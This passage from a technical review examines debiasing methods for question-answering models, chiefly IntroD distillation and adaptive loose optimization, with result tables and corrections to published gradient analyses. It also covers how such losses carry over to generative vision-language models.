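The student is the baseline network without the branches that model the shortcut. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ T_k log(T_k / q_k), which is zero when the student's probabilities q equal the target T. Because the teacher stays fixed and q comes from a softmax, the gradient on the student's score for answer k is again q_k − T_k.

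Suppose the ID prediction gives the right answer 0.9 and the OOD prediction gives it 0.3. The cross-entropies are 0.105 and 1.204, so the label's weight is 0.105 / 1.309 = 0.08. The target for the right answer is then 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.36. The table compares this with two other cases:

| ID prediction for the right answer | OOD prediction | Weight of the label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
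| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A low ID loss with a high OOD loss suggests that the model relied mainly on the shortcut, so the student learns mostly from the OOD prediction. Niu and Zhang give the example of a question asking whether an oven is electric. The photograph does not show whether it is, but the ID prediction is a confident "yes" because most training questions that begin with "is" have that answer.

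This is a drawback when the shortcut's answer is also clearly right. If the OOD prediction in the first row assigns the remaining 0.7 to another answer, the target for that wrong answer is 0.64, and the student learns to predict it because the label has too little weight to correct the mistake.

If the OOD loss is lower, the label gets most of the weight in the target. Niu and Zhang intend this to undo over-correction, as in the earlier photograph of two older men, where the debiased model scores "white" too low. Because the target uses the label and not the ID prediction, it restores credit for "white" only if some annotators gave that answer.

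With CF-VQA as the teacher, w is below 0.4 for 40% of the training examples in VQA-CP v2 and 25% of those in VQA v2. It is above 0.6 for only 4% in either dataset. Low weights are more common than high ones because training fits the ID prediction directly to these examples. For 9.6% of the examples in VQA-CP v2 and 0.4% in VQA v2, w is below 0.05 and the student learns almost entirely from the OOD prediction. This difference is consistent with the much stronger priors in VQA-CP v2.

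A hard variant sets w to 1 if the ID loss is at least as high as the OOD loss, and to 0 otherwise. In the first row of the table, the target would be the OOD prediction of 0.3. Niu and Zhang use this variant for teachers with weaker OOD accuracy, such as RUBi, because it keeps the student closer to the OOD prediction. With RUBi, the hard variant gives an OOD accuracy of 48.54%, compared with 45.95% for the soft version. They also use it for all the extractive models.

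### Accuracy with IntroD

Each pair of scores in the following table lists the OOD result, then the ID result. The scores for BERT and XLNet are F1 after training on first-sentence answers, and the rest are accuracies on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2.

| Network and teacher | Baseline | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, LMH | 39.79 / 63.42 | 52.01 / 56.35 | 51.31 / 62.05 |
| UpDn, CSS | 39.79 / 63.42 | 58.95 / 56.98 | 60.17 / 62.57 |
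| S-MRL, RUBi | 37.09 / 63.12 | 47.60 / 61.16 | 48.54 / 61.86 |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA | 37.09 / 63.12 | 55.05 / 60.94 | 55.17 / 63.40 |
| BERT, Learned-Mixin | 16.17 / 86.41 | 79.79 / 85.15 | 79.97 / 87.04 |
| XLNet, Learned-Mixin | 35.91 / 87.48 | 69.49 / 85.97 | 68.84 / 88.55 |

The student recovers most of the in-distribution accuracy that LMH and CSS lose. Its out-of-distribution score is within about a point of its teacher's or slightly higher. With CF-VQA, BERT and XLNet, the student's in-distribution score is higher than the baseline's.

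For LMH and CSS, most of the ID gain comes from yes/no questions. LMH's accuracy on them rises from 65.06% to 77.65% but remains below UpDn's 81.19%. OOD accuracy on number questions falls with every VQA teacher, from 31.12% to 27.13% with LMH and from 21.50% to 17.92% with CF-VQA.

"Other" questions are a better test because inverted guessing gains nothing on them:

| Teacher | Baseline | Teacher's score | Student's score |
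|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | 45.54 / 55.47 | 46.97 / 54.69 | 47.41 / 55.97 |
| CSS | 45.54 / 55.47 | 48.21 / 55.18 | 48.62 / 56.00 |
| CF-VQA | 41.60 / 53.43 | 45.61 / 50.11 | 46.73 / 54.05 |

All three students score higher than both their teacher and their baseline on both tests. This is stronger evidence that IntroD improves the trade-off than the overall scores are, although the students exceed the baseline's ID score by only about half a point.

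Another advantage of the BERT result is that both scores come from the same trained model, but BERT had little ID accuracy to recover because its teacher had lost only 1.3 points. IntroD also helps when the training answers are in the fifth sentence or later, raising F1 on the whole SQuAD development set from 72.30 to 73.48 for BERT and from 62.40 to 67.19 for XLNet. With all of SQuAD as training data, BERT scores 88.65 without debiasing, 88.44 with Learned-Mixin and 88.79 with IntroD, so IntroD at least does not lower the score when there is no strong position bias.

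XLNet's scores are less certain. It reaches only 80.58 with the full training set in Niu and Zhang's experiments, compared with 89.24 in those of Ko and colleagues, so some of its runs may have gone badly.

### Which parts of the method matter

Niu and Zhang compared several ways of weighting the mixture. The second column of the table below gives the label's weight in the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The third column gives the probability of "white" that a student would learn from the opening words alone in the earlier color questions, if the ID prediction matched the answer frequencies and the OOD prediction were uniform.

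| What the student learns from | Label's weight | "White" | LMH | CF-VQA | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the more accurate prediction | 0.92 | 0.76 | 43.04 / 64.09 | 39.25 / 64.12 | 43.59 / 64.01 |
| Both equally | 0.50 | 0.57 | 45.69 / 64.06 | 50.71 / 63.95 | 50.69 / 63.84 |
| IntroD's weights | 0.08 | 0.38 | 51.31 / 62.05 | 55.17 / 63.40 | 60.17 / 62.57 |
| Only the OOD prediction | 0 | 0.33 | 52.88 / 59.09 | 55.40 / 62.62 | 59.21 / 59.14 |

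The ID prediction is usually more accurate on the training data because it uses the shortcut, so weighting towards the more accurate prediction gives the label most of the weight on the biased examples. The student then relearns most of the prior, and its 0.76 for "white" is close to the 0.80 in the training answers. Equal weights preserve less of the prior but still too much. IntroD almost removes the prior from the average target, while giving the label a weight of 0.68 on the red and blue examples.

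Learning only from the OOD prediction works surprisingly well. It raises LMH's ID accuracy by 2.7 points, nearly half of IntroD's gain with LMH, and CF-VQA's by 1.7 points, about two thirds of IntroD's gain with CF-VQA. It also raises OOD accuracy slightly. Much of the improvement therefore comes from distillation itself, as in Utama and colleagues' test without flattening. IntroD's weights add only 0.4 points to the harmonic mean with LMH and 0.2 with CF-VQA, but 2.2 with CSS.

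Replacing the label in the target with the ID prediction lowers the OOD accuracy of LMH's student from 51.31% to 48.37%. Setting the weights from the predicted probabilities instead of the cross-entropies lowers it to 45.02%. In the example, using the probabilities would give the label a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.08, so more of the shortcut would remain.

Plain ensembling averages the two predictions at test time, without a student. With LMH, equal weights give 40.70% OOD accuracy and 63.33% ID accuracy. Even an ID weight of 0.1 lowers OOD accuracy from 52.01% to 47.35%. With either LMH or CSS, no mixture has a higher harmonic mean than the OOD prediction alone. A fixed weight cannot separate the examples where the shortcut helps from those where it misleads. IntroD separates them using the correct answers, which are available only during training.

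Niu and Zhang also retrained only the classifier, keeping the teacher's feature layers fixed. With LMH, this gave 51.91% OOD and 60.87% ID accuracy and achieved about four fifths of the full ID gain. CSS showed a similar pattern. The features in LMH and CSS must therefore have contained much of the information needed for good ID accuracy, which suggests that their ID loss came more from over-correction in the classifier than from poor learning from the images. With CF-VQA, retraining the classifier recovered only about half of the ID gain and lowered OOD accuracy to 52.38%, so changes to the features matter more there.

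### ID accuracy on the same copy

The ID scores for VQA above come from copies retrained on VQA v2. Niu and Zhang also tested the copies trained on VQA-CP v2, with and without IntroD, on their 8,000 held-out questions:

| Model | Held-out questions, all | Held-out, yes/no | VQA-CP v2 test, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | 58.38 | 67.17 | 72.58 |
| LMH with IntroD | 63.68 | 77.33 | 71.39 |
| CSS | 53.89 | 55.72 | 84.37 |
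| CSS with IntroD | 58.63 | 64.83 | 89.17 |
| CF-VQA | 57.86 | 66.24 | 90.61 |
| CF-VQA with IntroD | 59.96 | 66.81 | 90.79 |

IntroD improves all three methods here too, so its gains don't depend on retraining. But the table has no baseline without debiasing, so we can't tell from it how much of the ID loss remains. The closest comparison is the ordinary UpDn that Teney, Kafle and colleagues tested on their own 8,000 held-out questions, where it scored 64.73%. If the two samples are about equally hard, LMH with IntroD is only a point below that UpDn, and CSS with IntroD is about six points below.

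This weakens two of the paper's claims. Niu and Zhang report that CSS with IntroD is the only combination to score above 60% both ID and OOD, but it scores 58.63% on the held-out questions. They also say that CF-VQA with IntroD achieves the best of both worlds because its ID accuracy is higher than S-MRL's. That lead is only 0.28 points on VQA v2, and it can't be confirmed on the held-out questions because S-MRL has no score there.

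The yes/no scores suggest that IntroD corrects LMH's over-correction but not CF-VQA's. LMH alone scores higher on the shifted questions than on the held-out ones, but with IntroD its shifted score is six points below its held-out score, as one would expect from a model that uses some of the prior. Even with IntroD, CF-VQA scores 24 points higher on the shifted questions, possibly because its OOD prediction strongly favors rare answers and the student copies this prediction most closely on examples with common answers.

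Repeated runs do not settle the comparison with S-MRL. Over five random seeds, the students' standard deviations were below 0.2 points OOD and below 0.1 ID. But every run used the same teacher, so these figures exclude variation between teachers, which could easily exceed 0.28 points.

Distillation may also have less ID loss to repair than the CF-VQA row suggests. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances* (2022) lists CF-VQA without distillation at 53.55% OOD and 63.54% ID. The OOD score matches the one Song and colleagues give for CF-VQA with UpDn, and UpDn alone has about the same ID accuracy. On this evidence, CF-VQA loses ID accuracy on VQA v2 with S-MRL but not with UpDn.

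### Dependence on the teacher

Niu and Zhang name IntroD's dependence on the OOD prediction as its main limitation. On the sentence task, for example, the Learned-Mixin teacher raises HANS accuracy only from 62.0% to 63.1%, and the student reaches 63.2%. The student's ID accuracy is good, at 84.9%, but distillation cannot add robustness that the teacher lacks. Confidence regularization reaches 69.1% on HANS without a debiased teacher.

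A teacher that does well on VQA-CP may also do badly on a milder shift. On the GQA-OOD validation set, Ma and colleagues found that CF-VQA with S-MRL scored below its baseline on both common (head) and rare (tail) answers. Its head accuracy was 55.21%, compared with 60.44% for the baseline. A student of this model would therefore learn from an OOD prediction that is worse than the baseline's. The label would offset some of this, but Niu and Zhang did not test IntroD on GQA-OOD.

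Distillation can do well without an ID prediction when the teacher is stronger. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (Peng and Wei, 2025) uses D-VQA, a debiasing method with 61.91% OOD and 64.96% ID, as a frozen teacher for UpDn. The student's loss combines the usual answer loss with the KL divergence from the teacher's prediction. The student reached 62.86% OOD and 65.54% ID, both slightly better than the teacher's scores, and its ID score is two points above UpDn's. But the teacher was already more accurate than UpDn on both tests, so most of the improvement came from D-VQA, not distillation. The ID scores again come from VQA v2.

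Peng and Wei also weight each example according to how well the student does compared with the teacher. They intend to reduce the weight when the student is ahead, as a sign that it is fitting a common answer too closely. The printed formula does the reverse. If the student gives the right answer 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the weight is almost 1, and with the probabilities exchanged it is only 0.08. The weighting matters little in any case, since distillation without it already gives 62.43% OOD. (Their comparison tables pair IntroD's OOD score with LMH, 51.31%, with its ID score with CF-VQA, 63.40%, which describes no single model.)

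IntroD's students are about as large as the main network in their teachers, which probably helps. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, distilled models trained with eight debiasing methods into students of various sizes, on sentence-pair tasks and image classification. On average, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers ID and 7.3 points below OOD, and the differences were smallest when student and teacher were close in size. Larger teachers did not reliably produce more robust students.

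Cheng and colleagues also compared students with models of the same size that learned through the debiasing method alone. Distillation raised ID accuracy but left OOD accuracy almost unchanged. Niu and Zhang found much the same when their student learned only from the OOD prediction. When teacher and student differed greatly in size, distilling through a series of intermediate models reduced the average OOD gap between them from 7.3 to 5.9 points. Better training data reduced it to 5.4. These experiments did not include question answering or a mixture of biased and debiased predictions, so they provide little evidence on whether IntroD would still work with a much smaller student.

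## Adaptive loose optimization

Adaptive loose optimization (ALO), which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes only the size of the loss, so developers can add it to an ordinary network or to a debiasing method. Unlike IntroD, it needs no trained debiasing model as a teacher and no second round of training for a student. But it changes the loss by the same factor for every example in a batch (the group of examples that a network processes in one training step), so it is hard to see how it could act on a shortcut in particular.

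### The case for looser training

Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary and debiased models both fail because training minimizes the loss too strictly. Ordinary cross-entropy makes the link between a question's words and the common answer too strong, while debiased training keeps weakening it even where a slight preference for that answer would help. A looser loss should therefore leave this link weaker in an ordinary model and stronger in a debiased one.

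To decide how much to loosen, they compare the loss on the current batch, L_t, with the loss on the previous one, L_(t−1):

γ = min(L_(t−1) / L_t, 0.999)

The method then replaces the probability p of the right answer with p^γ in the loss. If the loss was 0.2 on the previous batch and is 0.3 on this one, γ is 2/3. The limit of 0.999 applies when the loss has fallen or hardly changed. In extractive question answering, the method makes the same change to the losses for the start and end of the answer.

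The reasoning treats the loss as a sign of the network's state. However, one training step changes the network very little, so most of the difference between consecutive losses comes from which questions are in each batch. For example, a network that has learned only the answer frequencies of the earlier color questions, where white is the answer to 80%, has an average loss of 0.64. The difference in its loss between two batches has a standard deviation of about 0.07 with batches of 256, the size used for VQA, and about 0.34 with batches of 12, the size used for SQuAD. So γ fluctuates even if the network doesn't change, and about half the batches get the maximum of 0.999.

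### One factor for the whole batch

A power inside a logarithm becomes a factor outside it:

−log p^γ = −γ log p

ALO multiplies the loss of every example in the batch by the same number, γ. If the loss has risen, ALO caps it at its previous value (γL_t = L_(t−1)). If the loss has fallen, ALO reduces it by only 0.1%.

Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 on every example in a batch, so the loss is 1.204 in natural logarithms. The paper's figure of 0.52 for the same probability uses base 10. If the previous batch had a loss of 0.80, γ is 0.664 and the new loss is also 0.80. The gradient on each right answer's score shrinks from −0.700 to −0.465.

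Unlike confidence regularization, ALO does not rescale the powers to sum to 1, so its exponent affects only the size of the loss.

Ma and colleagues support the method with a gradient analysis that contains an error. The ordinary gradient on the right answer's score has magnitude 1 − p. They substitute p^γ for p and get 1 − p^γ. This substitution would need the powers to be softmax probabilities themselves, but they don't sum to 1. The derivative of −γ log p has magnitude γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.664, the two expressions compare as follows:

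| Probability of the right answer | Ordinary gradient, 1 − p | Published term, 1 − p^γ | Correct term, γ(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.658 |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.551 | 0.465 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.066 |

Both terms are smaller than the ordinary gradient, so the paper's conclusion that ALO weakens the updates still holds. But the published term would keep 96% of the gradient on an example the network gets badly wrong and only 68% on one it already gets nearly right. Somewhat like focal loss, it would give more weight to the exceptions to the shortcut early in training. The correct term keeps 66% in every row, so ALO scales the gradients of all examples in the same batch equally.

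### What the formula leaves open

The formula for γ can describe quite different training procedures, depending on two details of the code.

One open question is whether the software holds γ constant when it computes the gradient. If it doesn't, it differentiates the whole product γL_t. When the loss has risen, that product equals L_(t−1), which doesn't depend on the current weights, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from the loosened loss on that batch. The published gradient analysis treats γ as a fixed number, which suggests that Ma and colleagues intended to hold it constant.

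The other detail is whether the code stores the original loss or the scaled one for the next comparison. If it stores the scaled loss, the cap can never rise again. The stored value becomes, in effect, the lowest batch loss so far, and γ compares every later batch with that minimum. The table shows how much of the ordinary gradient would remain in each case, for a series of batches that starts with a loss of 1.00:

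| Loss on the next batches | Original loss stored, γ constant | Original loss stored, γ differentiated | Scaled loss stored, γ constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1.20 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.89 |

In the description published with their code, Ma and colleagues mention only the ratio between the previous and current "optimization state", a description that fits all three columns.

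The stored loss may be the scaled one, since Ma and colleagues write the ratio in terms of the ALO loss itself in a further experiment. In that experiment, they replaced the previous batch's loss with the loss from n batches earlier, for n from 1 to 20. For UpDn with RUBi, a larger n slightly improved accuracy on VQA v2 and had no clear effect out of distribution. For BERT with Bias Product, a larger n made the results worse.

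They explain the BERT result by saying that the earlier loss may be smaller than the current one, which would set γ to 0.999. This is backwards, since γ reaches 0.999 when the earlier loss is larger. Even when corrected, the explanation doesn't work well if the code stores the original loss, because training BERT for two epochs (passes through the data) on the first-sentence examples takes about 4,700 batches, and the loss usually falls very little over 20 batches. If the code stores the scaled loss, n matters more. The code then keeps n separate minima, each taken over fewer batches and so usually higher, which weakens the loosening as n grows.

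The rest of this analysis takes the simplest reading, in which the code stores the original loss and holds γ constant.

### How a uniform factor could affect a shortcut

Multiplying the loss of every example by the same number doesn't change which predictions minimize the loss. If γ were independent of the answers in a batch, a network that recognizes only the words "What color is the" would still learn to give white a probability of 0.8. Weights that differ between examples do change this probability. In Language-Prior Feedback, for instance, a γ of 1 would lower it to 0.47.

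γ does depend slightly on the answers, because a batch with more exceptions to the shortcut has a higher loss. Suppose batches of ten color questions alternate between one exception and three, and the network has learned the usual frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The average loss is 0.43 with one exception and 0.85 with three. ALO leaves the first loss almost unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.51. Across both kinds of batch, white's share of the total weight rises from 80% to 83%.

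For an ordinary model, this slightly strengthens the prior, which is the opposite of what Ma and colleagues intend. For a debiased model, it works in the intended direction. With Bias Product, the combined prediction also starts at 0.8 for white, so the loosened loss again gives less weight to batches with many exceptions, and the main model keeps a little of the shortcut. Both effects are much smaller in batches of 256, where the share of exceptions varies less.

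ALO also slows learning on some batches. This probably would not weaken a shortcut in an ordinary network, because networks tend to learn shortcuts first. With less training, the network would still learn the shortcut but would learn less of everything else.

ALO may also affect debiasing methods through their question-only branch, if they have one. In the published gradient analysis for RUBi, ALO reduces the loss of the masked prediction but not that of the branch. A lower γ therefore gives the branch's loss more relative weight, which could change the mask and so the main model. Ma and colleagues do not test this. RUBi gains more ID accuracy from ALO than CF-VQA does, though CF-VQA also has a question-only branch.

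### Comparison with gradient clipping and learning rates

Gradient clipping, a common way to limit large updates, scales down the whole gradient vector if its length, called its norm, exceeds a fixed limit. Like ALO, it applies one factor to the whole batch, but ALO responds to a rise in the loss rather than to the size of the gradient.

The experiments already clip the gradient norm, with a limit of 0.25 for VQA and 1 for SQuAD, so ALO has an effect only when the scaled gradient is below the limit. For VQA, if the gradient has a norm of 1.0 and γ is 0.664, ALO reduces the norm to 0.664 and clipping then reduces it to 0.25, the same as without ALO. If the norm starts at 0.3, clipping alone gives 0.25 and ALO gives 0.20.

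In plain gradient descent, multiplying a step's loss by γ is the same as multiplying its learning rate by γ. For VQA, Ma and colleagues use Adamax, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running maximum of its past gradients. A constant factor on the loss cancels in that division, so multiplying every batch's loss by 0.999 would have almost no effect. A factor that changes between batches doesn't cancel, so it gives some batches less influence than others.

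The main results compare each model with and without ALO. Training the same models with a lower learning rate or a tighter clipping limit would help show whether any gain comes from comparing consecutive losses or just from smaller or steadier updates in general.

### Results on VQA

Ma and colleagues tested two ordinary networks and six combinations of networks with debiasing methods. The table below gives accuracy without and with ALO. The VQA v2 scores are for test-dev, part of the official test set, and "variant" again means CF-VQA without its image-only branch.

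| Model | VQA v2 | With ALO | VQA-CP v2 | With ALO | GQA-OOD validation, tail | With ALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 64.76 | 65.02 | 37.09 | 37.88 | 42.97 | 43.55 |
| S-MRL, RUBi | 63.28 | 65.09 | 47.61 | 47.13 | 42.57 | 43.44 |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA | 63.01 | 63.02 | 55.42 | 55.29 | 39.59 | 40.48 |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA variant | 62.63 | 63.32 | 54.04 | 55.02 | 35.83 | 40.72 |
| UpDn | 65.78 | 65.87 | 38.04 | 38.07 | 44.59 | 44.56 |
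| UpDn, RUBi | 64.94 | 66.02 | 39.57 | 39.20 | 45.01 | 44.58 |
| UpDn, CF-VQA | 65.47 | 65.43 | 54.02 | 53.98 | 41.34 | 40.91 |
| UpDn, CF-VQA variant | 65.19 | 65.91 | 37.59 | 37.93 | 45.12 | 44.71 |

ID accuracy on VQA v2 rises for seven of the eight models, though three of those gains are below 0.3 points. OOD accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rises for four models and falls for the other four. On the GQA-OOD tail, every model based on S-MRL improves and every model based on UpDn gets slightly worse.

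RUBi with S-MRL recovers ID accuracy best. It gains 1.8 points on VQA v2, enough to pass plain S-MRL, and loses only 0.5 points of its 10.5-point advantage on VQA-CP v2. Most of the ID gain is on "other" questions, where accuracy rises from 51.05% to 54.37%. With UpDn, RUBi also gains more than a point of ID accuracy, but in these runs it hardly debiases the network in the first place.

CF-VQA gets no such benefit. On the VQA v2 validation set, its accuracy with S-MRL falls from 61.11% to 60.99%. IntroD raised it by about 2.5 points on the same set.

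The largest gain in the table is for the CF-VQA variant with S-MRL on the GQA-OOD validation set, where accuracy rises by 4.9 points on the tail and 5.8 on the head. Both scores remain below those of plain S-MRL, so the gain only partly reverses the loss that the variant had caused. This looks more like a repair of poor training than a better balance between ID and OOD accuracy.

This gain also produces the paper's largest improvement in harmonic mean on VQA, from 48.33 to 52.68 on the test sets. This harmonic mean combines accuracy on VQA v2 with accuracy on all the GQA-OOD questions, which Kervadec and colleagues use as an ID score. Another set of harmonic means combines accuracy on the two VQA-CP datasets, both OOD. Combining VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 instead, as Niu and Zhang do, gives changes in the harmonic mean between −0.07 and +0.86 points. For RUBi with S-MRL, it rises from 54.34 to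 54.67.

Ma and colleagues used only one random seed, so differences this small are difficult to interpret. Results also vary between research groups. Cadene and colleagues reported 44.23% on VQA-CP v2 for RUBi with UpDn, nearly five points above the 39.57% here, whereas ALO changes every VQA-CP v2 score by less than one point.

Tuning on the VQA-CP test set would normally make a new method look better there, so the even split between gains and losses on VQA-CP v2 is fairly strong evidence that ALO does little for OOD accuracy on that benchmark. The evidence for a small ID gain is better, because Ma and colleagues chose the VQA v2 models by validation accuracy and then tested them on separate questions.

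The paper also includes pictures of the image regions that receive the most attention. For a question about a zebra's reflection in water, UpDn trained with ALO attends to the reflection. But a few selected pictures can't establish how often this happens, and the paper gives no overall measure of visual grounding like the one Han and colleagues used for GGE.

### Results on SQuAD

For extractive question answering, Ma and colleagues trained separate BERT models on all of SQuAD and on three subsets, with answers in the first, second or third sentence. They tested each model on the whole development set, on the questions with first-sentence answers and on the remaining questions, which gives twelve F1 scores for each method. The table shows the scores on the last two test sets after training on first-sentence answers, and the harmonic mean of all twelve scores.

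| Training of BERT | ID: first-sentence answers | OOD: other answers | Harmonic mean of twelve scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.67 | 15.97 | 41.73 |
| Ordinary, ALO | 86.59 | 15.77 | 42.67 |
| Bias Product | 86.85 | 21.07 | 50.38 |
| Bias Product, ALO | 87.56 | 19.80 | 50.74 |
| Learned-Mixin | 85.33 | 78.82 | 81.95 |
| Learned-Mixin, ALO | 85.90 | 79.18 | 82.42 |

Ordinary BERT has the largest increase in harmonic mean, even though seven of its twelve scores fell. The increase comes from a single low score, because the harmonic mean gives low scores great weight. BERT trained on third-sentence answers rose from 21.38 to 24.94 on first-sentence questions. If that score had stayed at 21.38, the mean would have been 41.68, slightly below the baseline.

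Ma and colleagues suggest that the gains on SQuAD are small because large pretrained models are already robust. That can't be the reason here, because BERT trained on answers in the first sentence scores only 15.97 on later answers. ALO doesn't remove this large position bias.

Bias Product changes as expected from the argument for looser training. After training on examples whose answers are in the first sentence, it gains 0.7 points in-distribution and loses 1.3 points out-of-distribution, so it seems to keep slightly more of the position shortcut.

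The gains are most consistent for Learned-Mixin, with eleven of its twelve scores 0.06 to 0.93 points higher with ALO. However, the twelve comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs, all with the same seed, because each trained model supplies three scores. Ko and colleagues' own run of Learned-Mixin scored 79.79 on later answers after first-sentence training, which is almost a point above the score here without ALO and also higher than the score with it.

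## Large pretrained models that generate their answers

UpDn learns from its VQA training set which answers are common, and can only choose from a fixed list. A vision-language model (VLM) generates its answer one token at a time, using an image encoder connected to a large language model pretrained on web-scale text. Because of this pretraining, it may associate bananas with "yellow" before it sees any VQA training questions.

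Fine-tuning, the further training of such a model on a particular task, adds up a cross-entropy term for each token of the answer:

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | q, v, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here q is the question, v is the image and y_t is token number t. The gradient on each token's score is still the predicted probability minus the label, so fine-tuning can teach the model the answer frequencies of its training set. But the model now starts fine-tuning with a prior from pretraining. Suppose it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 for any question about a banana's color, but only half the bananas in the fine-tuning set are yellow. The average gradient on "yellow" is then +0.4, so fine-tuning weakens the prior. If the fine-tuning set has no bananas, no training example corrects the prior directly.

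Counting the answers in the fine-tuning set therefore doesn't measure the whole prior, and counting them in the pretraining data is rarely practical. Researchers can instead run the model on the question without the image. The resulting probability, b(y | q), reflects both sources of the prior.

Free-form answers are also harder to score. In an example from Ma and colleagues' survey, the annotated answer is "playing basketball" and the model writes that the child is dribbling. Standard VQA accuracy counts this answer as wrong.

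Results from before 2025 suggest that pretraining raises both ID and OOD accuracy but leaves a large gap between them. The survey lists these scores for UpDn and two early pretrained models, ALBEF and BLIP:

| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 37.81 | 65.99 |
| ALBEF, choosing from a list, no pretraining | 40.10 | 64.00 |
| ALBEF, choosing from a list, pretrained | 45.20 | 70.30 |
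| ALBEF, generating, no pretraining | 36.60 | 61.40 |
| ALBEF, generating, pretrained | 49.60 | 72.10 |
| BLIP, generating, pretrained | 50.71 | 78.25 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that generative models seem more robust, but for ALBEF this is true only after pretraining. BLIP's gap of 27.5 points is almost as large as UpDn's 28.2.

### Which earlier losses carry over

Explicit loss weights are the easiest debiasing method to transfer to models that generate their answers. Language-Prior Feedback multiplies the loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the question-only probability of the right answer. For a generated answer, b is the product of the text-only probabilities of its tokens. This works for a short answer such as "white" but not for a long sentence. If each of ten tokens has a text-only probability of 0.8, their product is 0.11. At γ = 1, the sentence keeps 89% of its weight, even though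 each token is easy to predict from the text alone. Weighting the tokens separately would reduce each token's weight to 20%.

VPPO, a reinforcement-learning method from *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also works on individual tokens, concentrating training on those that matter most for perceiving the image. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, from 61.4% to 65.9% on two VQA tests outside the training domain. The closest alternative reached 65.4% without concentrating on these tokens, so the focus on perception explains little of the gain.

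Bias Product and LMH could combine the VLM's next-token probabilities with those of a text-only model. But a text-only model predicts spelling and grammar as well as likely answers. If "tennis" is split into the tokens "ten" and "nis", the text-only model is almost certain of "nis" after "ten", so the main model gets almost no gradient for finishing the word. At test time, the main model has to finish the word without the text-only model. It already learned to spell in pretraining, but long training with this loss might weaken that ability.

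CF-VQA's subtraction can work without any further training. A developer can run the model with and without the image and rank the answers by

log p(y | q, v) − log p(y | q)

The subtraction ranks answers by the same ratio of probabilities as an ideally trained Bias Product model, so it also changes the answer for the dark photograph of a banana to "green". It removes the whole prior, including the part that helps on ID data. It can also promote absurd answers, since an answer whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 has a ratio of 10. A practical version would first have to rule out answers that are improbable given both the question and the image.

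Adaptive loose optimization needs only the batch loss, so it applies unchanged to models that generate their answers. IntroD's student can match the mixed targets token by token if it shares the teacher's vocabulary. Confidence regularization suits generation even less than it suits VQA with a fixed list of answers, because there are tens of thousands of possible tokens. Count-based weights and AdaVQA's margins need a list of answers with known frequencies. A developer can compile this list from a fine-tuning set with short answers, but its frequencies don't include the prior from pretraining.

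### A penalty on learning from text alone

Instead of modelling the shortcut separately, Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, try to stop the VLM from learning it during fine-tuning. They compare the current model p with the model before fine-tuning, p_0, using two quantities:

R = log [p(y | q, v) / p_0(y | q, v)]

B = log [p(y | q) / p_0(y | q)]

R is the gain in the response's log-probability when the model's input includes the image, and B is the gain when it doesn't. R and B rose almost identically while LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open vision-language model, learned to follow instructions about images. Chen and Li take this as strong evidence that the improvement comes from text.

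The evidence is weaker than that, because R − B is the change in how much the image raises the response's log-probability. Equal curves mean that this contribution stayed the same, but it could still be large. For example, if the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.50 with the image and from 0.02 to 0.10 without it, R and B are equal, but the image still makes the response five times as likely. Much of a long response is also ordinary phrasing, which any model should learn to predict from text.

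The new loss is L + α|B|, which penalizes any change in the text-only likelihood. It therefore limits what fine-tuning adds to the prior but leaves the pretrained prior in place. Chen and Li tested it on three LLaVA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On eight general and captioning benchmarks, 21 of the 24 scores rose, mostly by less than two points. These benchmarks don't deliberately shift the answer frequencies, so the gains are weak evidence of better OOD accuracy of the kind VQA-CP measures.

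It is also unclear how the penalty produces the gains, because its weight, α, is only 0.00001. The gradients of the two log-likelihoods should be roughly similar in size, so the penalty would contribute about a hundred-thousandth of the total gradient. That seems too little to matter unless the code scales the two terms differently.

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, starts from a VLM that has already had this fine-tuning. At this stage, Chen and Li lower the text-only likelihood instead of holding it steady. They report that this cuts LLaVA-1.5 7B's rate of hallucination (describing things that are not in the image) by 27% on one benchmark. They compare against the model before preference training, so part of the reduction could come from preference training itself rather than from lowering the text-only likelihood.

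### When the text favors a wrong word

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how often current VLMs follow a language prior, using a word-completion task. The model sees a photograph and a caption with a blank, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text suggests volleyball, but the photograph shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball.

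For each of 2,839 items, Fang and colleagues compared the model's text-only guess g with the right word c:

prior strength = P(g) / (P(g) + P(c))

They also asked annotators to list the visual details relevant to the right word. Coverage is the share of these details that the caption mentions. They then used logistic regression to relate both measures to whether the model's completion was right.

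| Model | Coefficient for coverage | Coefficient for prior strength | Accuracy after correct probes, prior below 0.99 | Accuracy after correct probes, prior 0.99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.41 | −1.74 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.21 | −1.91 | 94.1 | 92.3 |
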